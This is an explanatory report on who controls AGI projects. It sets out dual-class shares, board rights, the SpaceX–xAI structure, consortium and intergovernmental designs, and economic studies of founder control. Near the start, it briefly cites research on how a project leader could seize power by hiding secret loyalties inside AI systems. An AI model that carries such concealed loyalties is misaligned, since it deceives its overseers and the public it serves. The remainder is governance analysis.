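# Founder Control and Shared Governance in AGI Projects and Consortia

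## What founder control and shared governance mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Companies, open-source groups and alliances of both are trying to build it. Many of these projects are under founder control, meaning that one founder or a small founding group can make the main decisions without anyone else's consent. Under shared governance, those decisions need the consent of several independent parties under agreed rules. The parties may sit inside one organisation, as when a board can overrule a chief executive. They may also be separate organisations that form a consortium by pooling some work, money or authority under a common agreement.

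Who controls an AGI project is a more contentious question than who controls most companies, partly because of the cost. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) expects the leading firms to need hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Few private investors can supply that much, and whoever does can ask for a say. Competition is another reason to share control, because a developer with a rival close behind loses its lead if it stops to test safeguards, and pooling the two projects would remove that pressure. Bostrom also thinks that rapid progress would move faster than regulation and leave more to the character and judgement of whoever holds the key posts, so one leader's honest mistake could do very great harm. A leader might also seize power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition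 to advanced AI, names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to do so with the technology. Such a leader might command an AI workforce loyal to nobody else, hide secret loyalties inside AI systems, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for a few insiders.

### What counts as AGI

The definition of AGI above is loose, and people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026)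 sets a much higher standard, requiring AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system with the range of an educated adult but an amateur's knowledge of tax could meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of such definitions and concludes that whether a system counts as AGI depends on which definition the speaker uses. Even the educated-adult standard does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

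The dispute matters in practice because if founders promise to merge, step down or share profits once AGI arrives, whoever rules on its arrival can trigger or delay those commitments. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint project of several governments gives that ruling, where one is necessary, to an expert committee. The draft also requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. I think a fixed date is a sensible precaution in any such agreement, because it stops the parties from waiting indefinitely while they dispute what counts as AGI.

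### The powers a leader can hold

Competition officials have to decide who controls a company when they review deals, and their definitions also work well for AGI projects. The European Commission (2008), in its notice on which deals count as mergers, defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. By this definition, a founder who could overrule a colleague has control even if he never does so.

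A party has sole control if it can determine strategic decisions alone, or if it is the only party able to block them. Two or more parties have joint control if each can block strategic decisions, so that they have to agree. The European Commission looks for vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers, and one of these may be enough for control. A veto over the choice of technology can also count where technology is central to the business. A veto over winding up the company, raising capital or amending its statutes does not count, because minority investors normally hold such rights to protect their money.

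For an AGI project that list is too short, because a good deal of the power lies in chips and computer files. A fuller list has eight entries:

1. **Research direction:** what to build, by what method, and which values and behaviour to train into it.
2. **Hiring and firing,** above all of senior staff.
3. **Spending:** the budget, large investments and the terms on which the project raises money.
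4. **Access to computing power:** who may run what on the project's chips, and who can switch them off.
5. **Ownership of code and model weights.** The weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.
6. **Release or halt:** whether a model goes out to users, and whether training stops.
7. **Choice of successor.**
8. **Changing the rules,** including the rules that assign the other seven powers.

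Founder control is complete when one person holds all eight. Governance becomes shared as more of them come to require somebody else's consent.

The eighth power, control over changes to the charter, carries a different weight from the others. Outsiders who can only block changes to the charter do not run anything, which is why the European officials disregard that veto. But a founder who alone can rewrite the charter can take back whatever he gave away under it. Outsiders therefore need some control over charter changes to keep their other powers, though that control is worth little if they have no other powers to protect.

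Control also depends on the voting rule. If two partners have equal votes but one has the casting vote in a tie, the European Commission would normally find that partner in sole control, unless the casting vote is of little practical use, for instance because it applies only after several rounds of arbitration. If three equal owners each elect a third of the board and a simple majority decides, the Commission finds no joint control either, because any two owners can outvote the third and the winning pair may change from one decision to the next. This report's definition of shared governance is broader and includes the three-owner company, since none of the owners can act alone. But a founder who joins such a company gives up more than one who keeps a veto in a partnership, because the other two owners can overrule him on any decision.

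### Votes, profits and knowledge

Control rights are rights to make decisions, such as votes, board appointments and vetoes. Profit rights are claims on the money a company makes. The two often go to different people. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments in 119 young companies by 14 venture capital firms, and found that the contracts allocated profits, votes, board seats and claims on liquidation separately. Often the investors got full control if the company did badly, but gave up most of their control and kept their share of the profits if it did very well. An investor in a successful AI company can therefore have a large share of its profits and little control over its decisions.

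Founders can use the same separation, most simply through shares that carry extra votes. The separation also explains why generosity differs from shared governance. *Shared Code*, a proposal for AI companies from the Collective Intelligence Project, distinguishes four things that people call democratising AI: wider use of the technology, public input into its development, wider distribution of its benefits, and shared governance of it. A founder could let everyone use the model, consult the public on its behaviour and distribute the profits across the world, and still hold all eight powers.

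Residual control is the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open, and no contract covers every decision. Venture capital contracts contain many detailed contingencies, but Kaplan and Stromberg take the central place of control rights in them as evidence that they are still incomplete. If the parties could write down the right action for every case, it would matter little who had the vote. People drafting an AGI agreement are in a worse position than venture capitalists because they cannot describe the systems it will have to govern.

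Documents also do not show who gets their way. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. This report applies the same distinction to formal and real control. In a hypothetical AGI project, the lead designer owns 10%, and investors own the other 90% and appoint the board, which has the right to overrule her on anything. Only she understands the system's architecture. When she proposes a redesign, the board cannot tell whether a better one exists and fears picking a worse one, so it approves hers.

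Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to calculate how often each side's choice prevails. Let E be the chance that the board learns enough to choose for itself, and e the chance that the designer finds a workable plan. The board follows its own view whenever it has one, so the designer's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the designer's choice prevails 81% of the time and the board's 10%. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to act.

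The board is being reasonable. If its favourite plan is worth B to the investors and the designer's is worth 60% of that on average, then, leaving aside the cost of effort, the investors expect 0.1B + (0.81 × 0.6B), or about 0.59B. Without her they expect 0.1B. If hiring their own experts raised E to 0.5 and the designer worked as hard as before, they would expect 0.77B, and her choice would prevail only 45% of the time. But she would have less reason to work as hard, because the board would set her plan aside more often. The model's central trade-off is that giving a subordinate more real authority increases her initiative but reduces the superior's control.

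According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate has more power in practice when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when authority is split among several superiors, particularly if they must agree unanimously before they intervene. The last condition is a concern for anyone designing a consortium, because if five member organisations must all agree before they can overrule the chief scientist, the chief scientist may have more freedom than under one attentive owner.

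Merger law treats the designer's position in much the same way. The European Commission finds de facto joint control where the majority owner is only a financial investor and a minority partner alone has the know-how and plays a major part in running the business. The designer also shares control, because she can stall the project by withholding her knowledge but cannot make the investors fund it. Her position weakens as soon as colleagues learn the architecture, while the investors keep their votes for as long as they hold their shares.

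### A scale of cooperation

The table lists six ways projects can join forces, ordered roughly by how closely they bind the participants, and shows which powers the founder usually loses in each. A contract can change any single entry.

| Arrangement | Powers that leave the founder | Powers that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | None entirely; a binding standard limits the decision to release or halt | The other seven |
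| Pooled research | Sole say over the direction, spending and results of the pooled work | All eight over the founder's own project |
| Joint venture | Sole say over all eight powers inside the venture | All eight over whatever stays outside it |
| Foundation that owns the common work | Ownership of code and weights, and changes to the foundation's rules; release too, if its licence terms restrict it | Often research direction, hiring, spending and the founder's own computing power |
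| Full merger | All eight, for the founder of an absorbed project | Possibly all eight, for the founder of the absorbing one |
| Intergovernmental project | Final say over research aims and spending; computing power, weights, release or halt, choice of the project's head, and its rules | Day-to-day research and hiring, if the founder's company works as a contractor |

Under shared standards, developers might agree to run the same safety test before each release, but each founder still decides what to do with the result unless the agreement lets someone else enforce it.

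Pooled research creates less of a separate business than a full joint venture does. The European Commission regards a venture that does only research and development as auxiliary to its parents' businesses, because it has no market presence of its own. A joint venture that operates as a full business has its own management, money, staff and assets, but its parents can still make the strategic decisions. In both cases, how much the founder shares depends largely on what it contributes. A founder that contributes last year's model and keeps its best researchers on its own projects shares little, even if the voting rules are fair.

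A foundation or other common owner deals with that problem for the assets it receives. Visa began as a similar commercial arrangement. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, Dee Hock persuaded Bank of America to spin off its credit card business into a company owned by the banks that used the card, arguing that the system could not work if one institution owned it. Visa later passed to outside investors, so even common ownership lasts only as long as the rules protect it. A commonly owned project can still have a single leader. A "benevolent dictator for life" oversees the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, while Debian, which maintains a version of the whole system, has a democratic constitution.

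In a full merger, separate organisations become one, or one absorbs another. The European Commission also recognises de facto mergers, where companies keep their legal identities under a permanent single management. At this end of the scale, closer integration no longer means that founders share more control. If one founder's company absorbs another's, that founder now controls both. Bostrom describes a version of his model in which a single AGI company buys up its competitors. Whether anyone then shares in governing the merged company depends on its board and charter.

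Intergovernmental projects bring in states as owners. The usual precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose member countries were shareholders, with votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers it to the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes. Under Forethought's later plan for AGI, member states would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing the basic values that developers train into it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

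Half the data centres would be on American soil, where the United States could seize them, so the plan adds safeguards beyond votes. Each founding member would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and its leadership would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. These safeguards protect governments from one another more than from the contractor, whose founder would still direct the researchers and, like the designer with her 10%, might be the only person who understood the system.

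## How founders hold control

Real control that rests on knowledge can fade, so founders with enough bargaining power also obtain formal rights. Many start with high-vote shares.

### High-vote shares

If every share carries one vote, a founder who sells more than half of the company gives the buyers enough votes to overrule her. Dual-class shares avoid this by giving some shares more votes than others. They are common among US technology firms and typically give founders and insiders 10 or even 20 votes per share, according to Fortune (2026). Companies tend to say these shares let founders pursue a long-term vision, while critics object that they make founders less accountable.

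Suppose a company has N shares. The founder holds a fraction f of them, each with ten votes, and everybody else's shares have one vote each. The founder then has 10fN votes and the others have (1 − f)N. Together that makes N(1 + 9f) votes, so the founder's share of the vote is

10f / (1 + 9f)

Suppose a founder holds a fraction f of a company's shares, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founder then has 10f/(1 + 9f) of the votes. A majority requires this to exceed 1/2, which means 20f > 1 + 9f, or 11f > 1, so the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, about 9.1%. If the founder's shares carry k votes each instead of ten, the threshold is 1/(k + 1).

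| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Votes with a 5% stake | Votes with a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 34% | 71% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 51% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 84% | 96% |

Shares with ten votes each are particularly useful to founders who need a lot of outside money, as AGI developers do. A founder who starts with the whole company and gives up a fifth of her stake in every funding round would lose her voting majority in the fourth round with ordinary shares, but not until the eleventh with ten-vote shares.

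The 9.1% threshold applies only if nobody else has high-vote shares. If early colleagues and investors hold 5% of the company in ten-vote shares, the founder's threshold rises to about 13%.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), which matches the formula's result for a 13% stake. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's tally from the company's May 2026 annual meeting, gives a more exact figure of 3.42 billion votes. That is about 61% of all the votes in existence, based on a total calculated from the attendance that Meta (2026) reported.

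A proposal about the dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote at that meeting. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour, but even if all of them had been, it would have received only about 34%. One such resolution, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, recommends phasing out the extra votes within seven years or another period that the board can justify. That would work as a sunset clause, which ends a special right at a set date or event, but Zuckerberg would have to agree to it.

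### Board seats and board votes

Shareholders elect directors, and the board normally hires and fires the chief executive. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can still lose the job if the directors fire her before she replaces them. One protection is to reserve some board seats for a particular class of shares. If the founder holds most of that class, she appoints those directors and can remove any who turn against her.

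Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, negotiated stronger control at her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Information, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (2025), described documents for a planned $2 billion investment led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The terms gave Murati a board vote equal to those of all the other directors combined, plus one. Investors therefore could not outvote her by adding directors. She would have five votes against four other directors, and eleven against ten if investors added six more.

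Drawing on the same reporting, Garfinkle (2025) notes in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 votes each. The company declined to comment and the deal had not closed, so the final terms may have differed.

Investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about the idea. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures thought it solved a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each funding round and can end up controlling the board. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors lose their role in decisions such as when to sell the company. Okike's objection seems right if a board's purpose is to check the founder, because the other directors can still ask questions and give advice, but the founder doesn't need anyone's consent.

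### Offices, ideas and followers

Much of what a project does is decided without a vote. The chief executive hires staff and directs spending, the chief technical officer directs research, and the chairman leads the board that is supposed to supervise them both. A founder who holds all three posts can settle most questions of research, hiring and spending before anyone else can object.

Intellectual property can give a founder power that survives dismissal. Suppose a founder writes the core training code before the company exists, keeps the copyright and lets the company use the code under a licence that she can cancel. The board could fire her, but it would then have to replace the code or accept her terms. She would not have this power if she had transferred the copyright to the company or granted it a permanent licence. The same applies to model weights and to whatever the founder invents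 next. A founder who runs several companies can choose which of them gets a new idea unless the charter or the law limits that choice.

A founder's knowledge and following are harder to write into a contract, but they are often the reason investors agree to the other terms. Justin Stevens of the firm Overlap Holdings told Garfinkle that such provisions sometimes just put in writing that the founder is already in charge. Elon Musk used this kind of leverage at Tesla in early 2024, when he wrote that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. He described 25% as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

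### Musk's position at SpaceX

Musk can outvote all other shareholders combined at SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and class B shares carry ten. The prospectus projected that Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. They did, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

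Musk's economic stake in SpaceX was 48.4% at the end of June, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). That figure includes 350 million shares that he could buy with options and 1.3 billion restricted shares that he has not yet earned. Without those, he owns about 36% of the company.

Musk can already vote his restricted shares, although he may never earn them. He earns one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth. Together, the restricted shares carry about a fifth of the company's votes. Musk would still have about 78% of the votes without them, so they mainly let him sell or dilute more of his other shares while keeping control.

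Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. All shareholders elect the other three, and Musk has a majority in that vote too. As chairman, chief executive or founder, he can also call a special shareholder meeting alone. Other shareholders need half of the voting shares to call one, and since Musk has about 46% of them, nearly all the others would have to act together.

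Only a majority of the class B votes can remove Musk from the board or as chief executive and chairman, and he holds about 92% of that class. In a letter that Fortune (2026) described in May, shareholders pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. By contrast, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters before the listing that boards of dual-class companies typically keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even where the founder has most of the votes.

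Musk would also keep these rights after selling most of his stake. Class B shares generally become class A shares when sold, so the number of class B shares falls as he sells. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, if the other class B holders kept their shares, he could reduce his stake to less than 4% of the company and about 22% of the votes and still choose five of the eight directors and block his own removal. The right to elect 51% of the board lasts as long as a single class B share exists, as the Council of Institutional Investors complained in a letter to the company (CII (2026)).

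Other SpaceX shareholders cannot change the rules to get around Musk, because any charter amendment that alters the rights of class B shares needs that class's approval. Certain mergers and sales need it too. SpaceX may issue new class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The shares keep their ten votes each after some transfers to relatives, trusts and charities, so Musk has considerable say over who controls the company after him.

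Directors still have legal duties, but shareholders would find it difficult to enforce them. To sue on SpaceX's behalf, a shareholder or group needs 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. The audit committee will review many deals between SpaceX and its directors or large shareholders, which is a useful check on self-dealing. However, Musk can vote the committee's two initial members out of their seats.

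### Why the xAI merger shared no control

The merger joined an AI developer to a much larger business. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes Musk's social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while the satellite internet segment earned $4.4 billion. The stock market listing then raised $85.7 billion, partly for computing infrastructure. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported spending about $15.8 billion on AI computing in a single quarter. Musk also planned to train Grok 5, the next major version of xAI's model, on all the data SpaceX had ever produced.

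None of this required Musk to share a decision with anyone new. He controlled both companies, so SpaceX accounted for the deal as one "between entities under common control", and he gained votes afterwards. xAI had promised him a series of share awards if its value reached certain targets, and these had become awards of SpaceX shares with one vote each. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the awards, along with the first instalment, which he had already earned, and replaced them with the 302 million restricted class B shares. These carry ten votes each, and he could vote them at once. They now represent nearly 5% of all votes.

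Musk can also keep nearly all of his voting power when SpaceX buys a company that somebody else controls, if SpaceX pays in one-vote shares. At the offer price, its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, would take about 444 million new class A shares and reduce Musk's voting share from 82.3% to about 81.8%. 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, also put the fall at less than one percentage point after the purchase closed in August.

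By the same arithmetic, SpaceX could merge with a company worth three times its own value, pay entirely in class A shares, and leave Musk with just over half the votes. He would then own about 11% of the combined company. Even though it contributed most of the assets, a rival that hoped to govern an AGI project jointly through such a merger would have to negotiate for class B shares, board seats that Musk could not revoke, or vetoes in the charter.

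A seat on SpaceX's board gives a rival little power if Musk can take it back. Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, a rival developer of frontier AI, is one of SpaceX's class B directors. SpaceX's board counts him as independent under stock exchange rules, but Musk can remove him at will, and his seat gives Google no veto over what SpaceX does with its models.

### What votes do not secure

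No share structure can make researchers stay. In January 2026, Mira Murati announced at a Thinking Machines staff meeting that she had dismissed Barret Zoph, her co-founder and chief technology officer. Two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by message before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that a group of key employees had returned to OpenAI within a week.

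A founder with a board majority can dismiss a colleague without anyone's consent, but she cannot make those who object stay. At OpenAI in 2023, the board reversed its dismissal of the chief executive after most of the staff threatened to leave. Departures can also weaken a founder's formal rights, because investors grant those rights partly because they value the team. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures had told Garfinkle that backers of Thinking Machines could expect to get their money back in the worst case, since a company such as Microsoft would pay that much to hire Murati and her team. After the resignations, The Decoder wrote that a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation might be in danger. New investors can insist on ordinary governance terms, and a founder who needs their money may have to accept.

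Suppliers of computing power have a different kind of leverage. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build its new AI capacity exclusively on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's prices and delivery dates now affect how fast he can train models, whatever his voting share. SpaceX also rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, and had recently signed a further $6.7 billion of contracts covering only six months. When contracts are that short, the supplier can soon raise the price or take the capacity back for its own models, and a founder who depends on it has to plan for that.

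A founder can reduce the risk by using suppliers with whom he has ties. xAI's subsidiaries lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, under three agreements worth about $20 billion in total. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is one of the class B directors whom Musk can appoint or remove. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries still guarantees the payments, and Musk's voting power does not release the company from that obligation.

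Governments can impose terms on the company or on the founder personally. SpaceX needed approval from the US communications regulator to buy radio spectrum for its satellites. It also won more than $6 billion of US government contracts in the second quarter of 2026, which gives the government some influence as a customer. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, accused Musk of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid a $20 million penalty and agreed to procedures for clearing his public statements about Tesla in advance. He also had to give up the chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive.

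## What is gained and risked when one person decides

A regulator can fine a founder and a supplier can charge her more, but neither normally takes over her decisions. Whether anyone else should share in those decisions depends partly on how her control affects the project. Economists and lawyers have studied this for ordinary companies, mostly by asking whether founder control makes a company more valuable. They have paid less attention to people who own no shares, and an AGI project could do those people great harm.

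### Ownership and unfinished contracts

The standard economic argument for giving control to one party comes from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's work in 1986, which Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. In their theory, whoever owns an asset has residual control over it, which is the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. The owner can refuse to let anyone else use the asset, which strengthens her position whenever the parties renegotiate. People can foresee this, so they put less work into an asset that someone else owns.

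Suppose a founder could develop a training method that works only with one company's code. The work would take three years of her time, which she values at $60 million, and the method would be worth $100 million. She can't get a contract for it in advance, because nobody can describe the method before it exists. If investors own the code, she has to bargain with them once the work is done. They need her know-how and she needs their code, so assume they split the $100 million equally. She would get $50 million for time she values at $60 million, so she never starts, which economists call the holdup problem.

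If she owns the code, she could take the method to other backers and make $80 million. Staying with the original investors adds only $20 million, and an equal split of that leaves her with $90 million in total. She does the work, and the parties together are $40 million better off.

Her ownership can discourage other people in the same way. A chip supplier could add another $30 million of value by spending $20 million to adapt its hardware. If it expects to keep only half of what it adds, it would lose $5 million, so it refuses. Giving the supplier ownership of the code might persuade it to invest, but the founder would then stop work. Since her work yields a net gain of $40 million and the supplier's only $10 million, she should own the code. More generally, control should go to the party whose effort matters most and is hardest to specify in a contract.

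That rule favours the founder of a young AGI company, which may consist of little besides her ideas and a few colleagues. It favours her less once the project depends mainly on other people's research and on data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Hart and Moore also found that two parties should not both hold a veto over the same asset. Neither could then use it alone, so both would bargain from a weak position and invest too little. This is an objection to some forms of shared governance, but it applies mainly when people invest in their own skills. Joint ownership can do better when the investment improves the asset itself, as training improves a model's weights.

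*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019 working paper, revised 2026) applies the holdup argument to founders' extra votes. In the model, a founder chooses how hard to work at the start, and the company's cash flow rises in proportion to her effort. She later diverts a growing share of that cash to projects and perks that she likes and shareholders don't. With ordinary shares, the shareholders dismiss her once her work is done, and they can't credibly promise not to. With dual-class shares she stays, and the prospect of those private benefits makes her work harder.

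Suppose the founder keeps 20% of the shares, expects to divert 10% of the cash on average, and values each diverted dollar at 50 cents. An extra dollar of cash flow is then worth (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 23 cents to her, compared with 20 cents if she expects dismissal. In the model, her effort rises by the same proportion, 15%. Shareholders receive more than they would with ordinary shares only in years when she diverts less than about 13% of the cash. They therefore gain while the company is young and lose as she becomes entrenched and diverts more.

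Kim and colleagues tested this on US companies between 1971 and 2022, comparing about 230 that had switched from ordinary to dual-class shares with others that had not. They measured value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year of the switch, relative to the comparison group, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten years. Patent output stayed higher. Both effects were concentrated in industries where investments are hard to reuse elsewhere and holdup should therefore matter most.

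Companies choose when to switch, so the comparison isn't an experiment. But the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this comparison better evidence than simply comparing companies with and without extra votes.

### A vision that outsiders cannot check

In the holdup model, a founder wants control partly for benefits that she won't share. Goshen and Hamdani (2016) give a more favourable account in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, arguing that entrepreneurs want control to carry out a plan they sincerely believe will beat the market. If the plan works, every shareholder profits in proportion to their stake. But the founder can't prove to outsiders that the plan is good or that she is the right person to carry it out.

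Losses partway through a project may come from an incompetent or lazy founder, a temporary setback, or bad luck, and investors can't tell which from the losses alone. Even if the founder and investors have the same facts, they may disagree about what will happen next. Investors want the right to dismiss the founder because she might be wasting their money, and she wants to prevent that because they might stop a good project too early.

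Goshen and Hamdani illustrate this with Henry Ford. Investors controlled Ford's first car company and wanted to start selling at once, but he insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually closed the company. At his second, investors replaced him after the same argument. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful companies in history.

The second company also succeeded without Ford, becoming Cadillac and producing the car he had designed. The story shows how much Ford valued the power to overrule his investors, though Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that it does not show that entrepreneurs are always right.

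The argument also applies to AGI. A founder may believe that a particular training method will produce safer systems, but be unable to demonstrate this for years. She may also want to delay a release that investors consider ready, much as Ford did. But outsiders may be unable to tell a good vision from a bad one. Adams and Ferreira (2026) point out in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that any arrangement that protects founders with good visions will also protect those with bad ones.

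### Why the case weakens with time

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, are sceptical of dual-class listings in general but argue mainly against permanent ones. Even if a founder is the best possible leader when her company lists its shares, she may not be twenty years later. She gets older, the business changes, and she may pass control to an heir with no talent for running it. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping voting control, so they bear less and less of the loss from their own mistakes.

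Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who built Viacom into a $40 billion media group. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer walk, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom's equity but had no say in the fight over its control. A settlement left Redstone in control before any court ruled on his competence. The founders of Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it went public with a structure that gave them control for life, which could be fifty years or more.

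Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily when it lowers the company's value. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company, and giving up her extra votes would raise its value by $1 billion. Her shares would gain $100 million. If control is worth $300 million to her in salary, status and influence, she will keep it, even though she and the other shareholders would together be $700 million better off if she gave it up. A founder with a smaller stake would turn down even larger gains.

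One proposal is a sunset clause that ends the founder's extra votes after perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless a majority of the shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. Kim and colleagues warn that a founder who expects to lose control has less reason to invest in the company now. The clause could also expire too late for an AGI project. If AGI arrives eight years after the company goes public, a fifteen-year clause leaves the founder in control of the company's most important decisions.

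Founder control can instead end when a specified event occurs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. This rule covers departures, but the founders could all stay and become less suited to the job. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Although the motive is charitable, this will widen the gap between voting power and financial stake that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel.

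The evidence on value mostly fits the view that the benefits fade. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), who matched 563 dual-class listings with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets at the end of the listing year, but less from the seventh year onwards. Only companies with founder-managers under 49 had the early premium.

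Extra votes may do less than expected to keep chief executives in their jobs. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, compared 79 dual-class companies with two similar single-class companies each. According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, the typical dual-class chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing, compared with 4.4 years at single-class companies. Takeovers explain the difference, because buyers acquired single-class companies twice as often. Excluding takeovers, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups, and those who performed poorly seemed about equally likely to lose their jobs.

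So extra votes do not usually make a chief executive impossible to remove. But this is a small sample of venture-backed companies, and it offers limited reassurance about SpaceX, where only a vote that Musk controls can remove him.

### Founder control and the value of start-ups

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested whether founders who keep control end up with less valuable companies. He argued that a start-up needs co-founders, experienced managers and investors, that the best of them ask for a say in return, and that a founder who refuses keeps control of a less valuable company. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, instead gave investors three of the five board seats. They replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million.

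Wasserman used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups from 2005 to 2012. He scored founder control from 0 to 2, giving a company one point if a founder was still chief executive and one if founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. He compared this score with the company's value just before its latest round of investment, adjusting for its age, its managers' experience and the type of investor. About half of the companies answered more than once, so he could also follow individual companies as their founders gave up control.

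In those comparisons, each extra point of founder control reduces the logarithm of company value by 0.158, which is a fall in value of about 14.6%. Across all the companies, the reduction is 0.199, or about 18.0%. Wasserman reports the falls as 17.1% and 22.0%, but those percentages are how much more a company is worth with one point less control. At these rates, a company whose founder has both the top job and control of the board is worth roughly 27% to 33% less than one whose founder has neither, other things being equal.

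The relationship was absent in companies up to two years old and clear from the third year. This fits the idea that founders are best at the early technical work and that the company later needs other skills. Wasserman found no significant difference in the effect between industries that need a lot of capital and other industries, though he had expected a stronger effect in the capital-intensive ones, which would have been relevant to AI.

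Following the same company over time removes the effect of anything about it that stays constant, such as the founder's talent, but not the effect of changes in its fortunes. If sales of a product suddenly surge, the company's value rises and venture capitalists ask for board seats. Control and value would then move in opposite directions even if giving up control did not raise the company's value. Wasserman does not assume that causation runs only one way.

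The companies he studied had also raised a median of only $7 million. AI founders such as Mira Murati have negotiated for hundreds of times as much without giving up control, so the trade-off he describes may not apply to founders whom investors are very eager to back.

### Returns on dual-class technology shares

Stock market returns seem to support the opposite conclusion. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated the returns on 9,253 US listings from 1980 to 2024. He assumed an investor bought at the end of the first day's trading and held the shares for three years, or until they left the market or the data ended in December 2025. He compared these returns with those of the whole stock market and of established companies of similar size and valuation.

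| Type of listing | Number | Average return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
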